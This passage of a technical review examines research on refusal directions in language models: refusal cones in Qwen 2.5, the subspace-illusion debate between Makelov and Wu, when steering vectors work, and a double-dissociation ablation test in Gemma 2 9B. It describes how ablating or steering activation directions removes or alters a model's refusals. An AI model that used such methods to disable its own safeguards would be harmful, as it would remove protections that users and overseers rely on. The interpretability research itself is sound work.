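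In this example, one unit produces a two-dimensional cone, so a cone alone is not evidence of several mechanisms. If the same account holds for larger cones, their edges should be weaker, because ablating one of five equal components that feed the unit removes only a fifth of the sum. In the experiments, the weakest directions did become much less effective as the cones gained dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported larger cones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest this is because these models' activation spaces have more room for distinct refusal directions.

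They also found that trying several directions from a cone on each prompt worked better than repeated attempts with a single direction when the number of attempts was small. They take this as a sign that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal, but a single unit could also produce this result. For a prompt with a = 2 and b = 0.5, only ablating v switches the unit off, while for a prompt with a = 0.5 and b = 2, only ablating r does.

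### What the independence test leaves out

The main comparison uses a cosine at the last token of the prompt. Two directions could be independent there but affect each other at earlier tokens or while the model generates its answer. Wollschläger and colleagues also enforced independence only in the first 90% of layers, because enforcing it closer to the output constrained the model's responses too much.

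A cosine also depends on both the activation's component along a direction and its total length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that adding a vector to an activation changes both its angle to the vector and its length. Adding 5 along v to the activation with components 3 along v and 4 along r leaves the component along r at 4, but lowers the cosine with r from 0.8 to about 0.45. The paper's experiments suggest that models encode the concepts it tested mainly in the activation's direction, which is a reason to track cosines. But recording the raw component along r as well would show whether it had changed.

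Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all the refusal directions on the same target responses. They acknowledge that this may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions that control refusal may remain undiscovered. Their condition compares refusal directions only with one another, so a direction could be independent of all the others and still affect how the model answers medical questions.

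### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also change behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies this problem in activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another prompt.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input through to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

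Suppose the input is 1, and someone patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, so the direction appears to carry the input, but the patch works by using the variation in the unread unit to activate the dormant one.

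Ablation can produce the same illusion. With an input of 5, ablating the halfway direction turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), which makes the output zero. Ablating the third unit instead also makes it zero. Because these two directions are orthogonal, a researcher might conclude that the network has two separate mechanisms, although in normal use the signal passes only through the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Each sentence stops before the recipient's name, so the correct next word is "Mary". They patched in activations from a version with the first two names in the opposite order, trying to make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction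 above 100% means the average preference reversed.

| Part of the network patched | One direction | The same direction without its unread part | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction depends heavily on a part that doesn't affect the rest of the network, and patching the whole MLP doesn't reduce the preference at all. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions to be common in MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They suggest these directions also explain the earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

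### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check for an unread part also rejects good explanations. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct answer. The output depends on twice the second unit plus the third, so changes along (0, −1, 2) have no effect. The third unit's direction lies partly along this unread direction. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains has 20% of the original effect. With inputs of 1 and 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

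Wu and colleagues argue that this is normal, because nothing prevents a network's activations from varying along directions that don't affect later layers. They therefore think the supposed illusions reflect how networks really distribute information. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, since rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one.

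In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only produce one particular answer.

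The objection to the unread-part check is sound, but it doesn't explain why patching GPT-2's whole MLP had no effect, when patching the copying network's whole hidden layer changes the output completely. Either GPT-2's MLP plays little part in the task, or it contains two contributions that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

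Whether an intervention uses a normal or a dormant pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control a model, but it does matter for the claim that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues' directions lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely because all information about a token's earlier processing reaches later layers through that stream. Wollschläger and colleagues also weakened one of the independent directions using prompts built for that purpose, which shows that text can affect the direction but leaves open whether it varies much on ordinary prompts.

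### When steering is reliable

Recent work has looked for geometric properties that predict whether adding a direction will have its intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-in-means directions for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model. Steering usually worked on average, but it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test prompts. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

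Steering was more reliable when the difference vectors from the training examples pointed in similar directions. Each pair of contrasting answers gives one difference vector, and the steering direction is their average. If the vectors all have the same length, their average cosine with the steering direction equals the length of the average divided by their length. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the individual vectors were about twice as long as their average, which would make the average cosine about 0.5. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, which would make it less than 0.25, so the steering direction would account for less than about 6% of a typical vector's squared length.

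Steering also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. This agrees with Bhattarai and Alhanai, who found that their signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steering strength, at 0.74 even after they controlled for differences between datasets. The number of dimensions over which the activation differences spread was a much weaker predictor.

Other studies consider where in the network to steer:

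- *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that agreement between difference vectors, measured layer by layer, tracks where steering becomes effective. The best layers depend strongly on the concept, so a test at one fixed layer could wrongly suggest that a direction has no effect.
- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how well 24 families of concepts aligned with the matrix that converts activations into word scores. In five models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Steering failed when the model represented a concept only non-linearly.

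Some concepts don't have a single direction. For example, models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a straight line between two days leaves the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along the curve moves the model's output smoothly from one state to the other, while the effects of straight-line steering are harder to predict. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* assumes that concepts are linear but not that they are orthogonal. It attributes some of the variation in steering's effects between prompts to overlap between concepts, and concludes that the result depends on the individual prompt.

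The angle between two behaviours' directions, which is not one of these predictors, can be a poor guide to their effects. Braun derived directions for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the directions performed about equally well overall. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 refusal directions increased correct and mistaken refusals in nearly the same proportion. They describe the directions as a single control knob that changes how the model refuses more than whether it does. They tested strengths from weak to nearly saturated. At the highest strengths, the model refused almost everything, which would hide differences between the directions. The four non-safety directions approached that point slightly more gradually than most of the others.

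Showing that a direction reliably has its intended effect also doesn't show whether it has side effects. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that directions that steer more strongly might do more damage to fluency or performance on other tasks.

### What a causal test needs besides an angle

A test of causal separability has to run both ways, because only a double dissociation can rule out a single shared resource. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ran such a test in Gemma 2 9B on refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. For each direction, the researchers removed the 250 sparse autoencoder features most closely associated with it at layer 20.

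| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

This is a double dissociation, and removing random features had no effect. But the evaluation used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, so it could easily have missed a small side effect.

The result also varied by layer. When Khindkar and Povarova removed the harm features at layer 31 instead, the model became more compliant on questions about itself as well, by 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.35). An intervention that leaves other behaviour unchanged at one layer therefore may not do so at another. After an intervention, researchers should also track the other direction through every later layer and while the model writes its answer, since an effect may appear only several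 layers later.

The result also depends on which behaviour is measured. Removing the self-reference features seemed to stop most refusals of questions about the model, but a language model's ratings of the answers showed little increase in compliance, because most of the lost refusals had become evasive replies. In another experiment, adding the harm direction on these questions left the refusals in place but roughly quadrupled the use of words about danger and harm. A count of refusals would have missed this change, just as tests of school maths would miss the drop in TruthfulQA scores that follows ablation. A broad test should therefore cover the style and content of the answers as well as several unrelated abilities.

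The test also needs prompts that were not used to find the direction. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, and found that directions fitted to only a few names could overfit. For refusal, the new prompts should cover unfamiliar kinds of harm and different wordings. Researchers should report results for each prompt as well as the average, because an average can hide prompts on which the intervention has the opposite effect.
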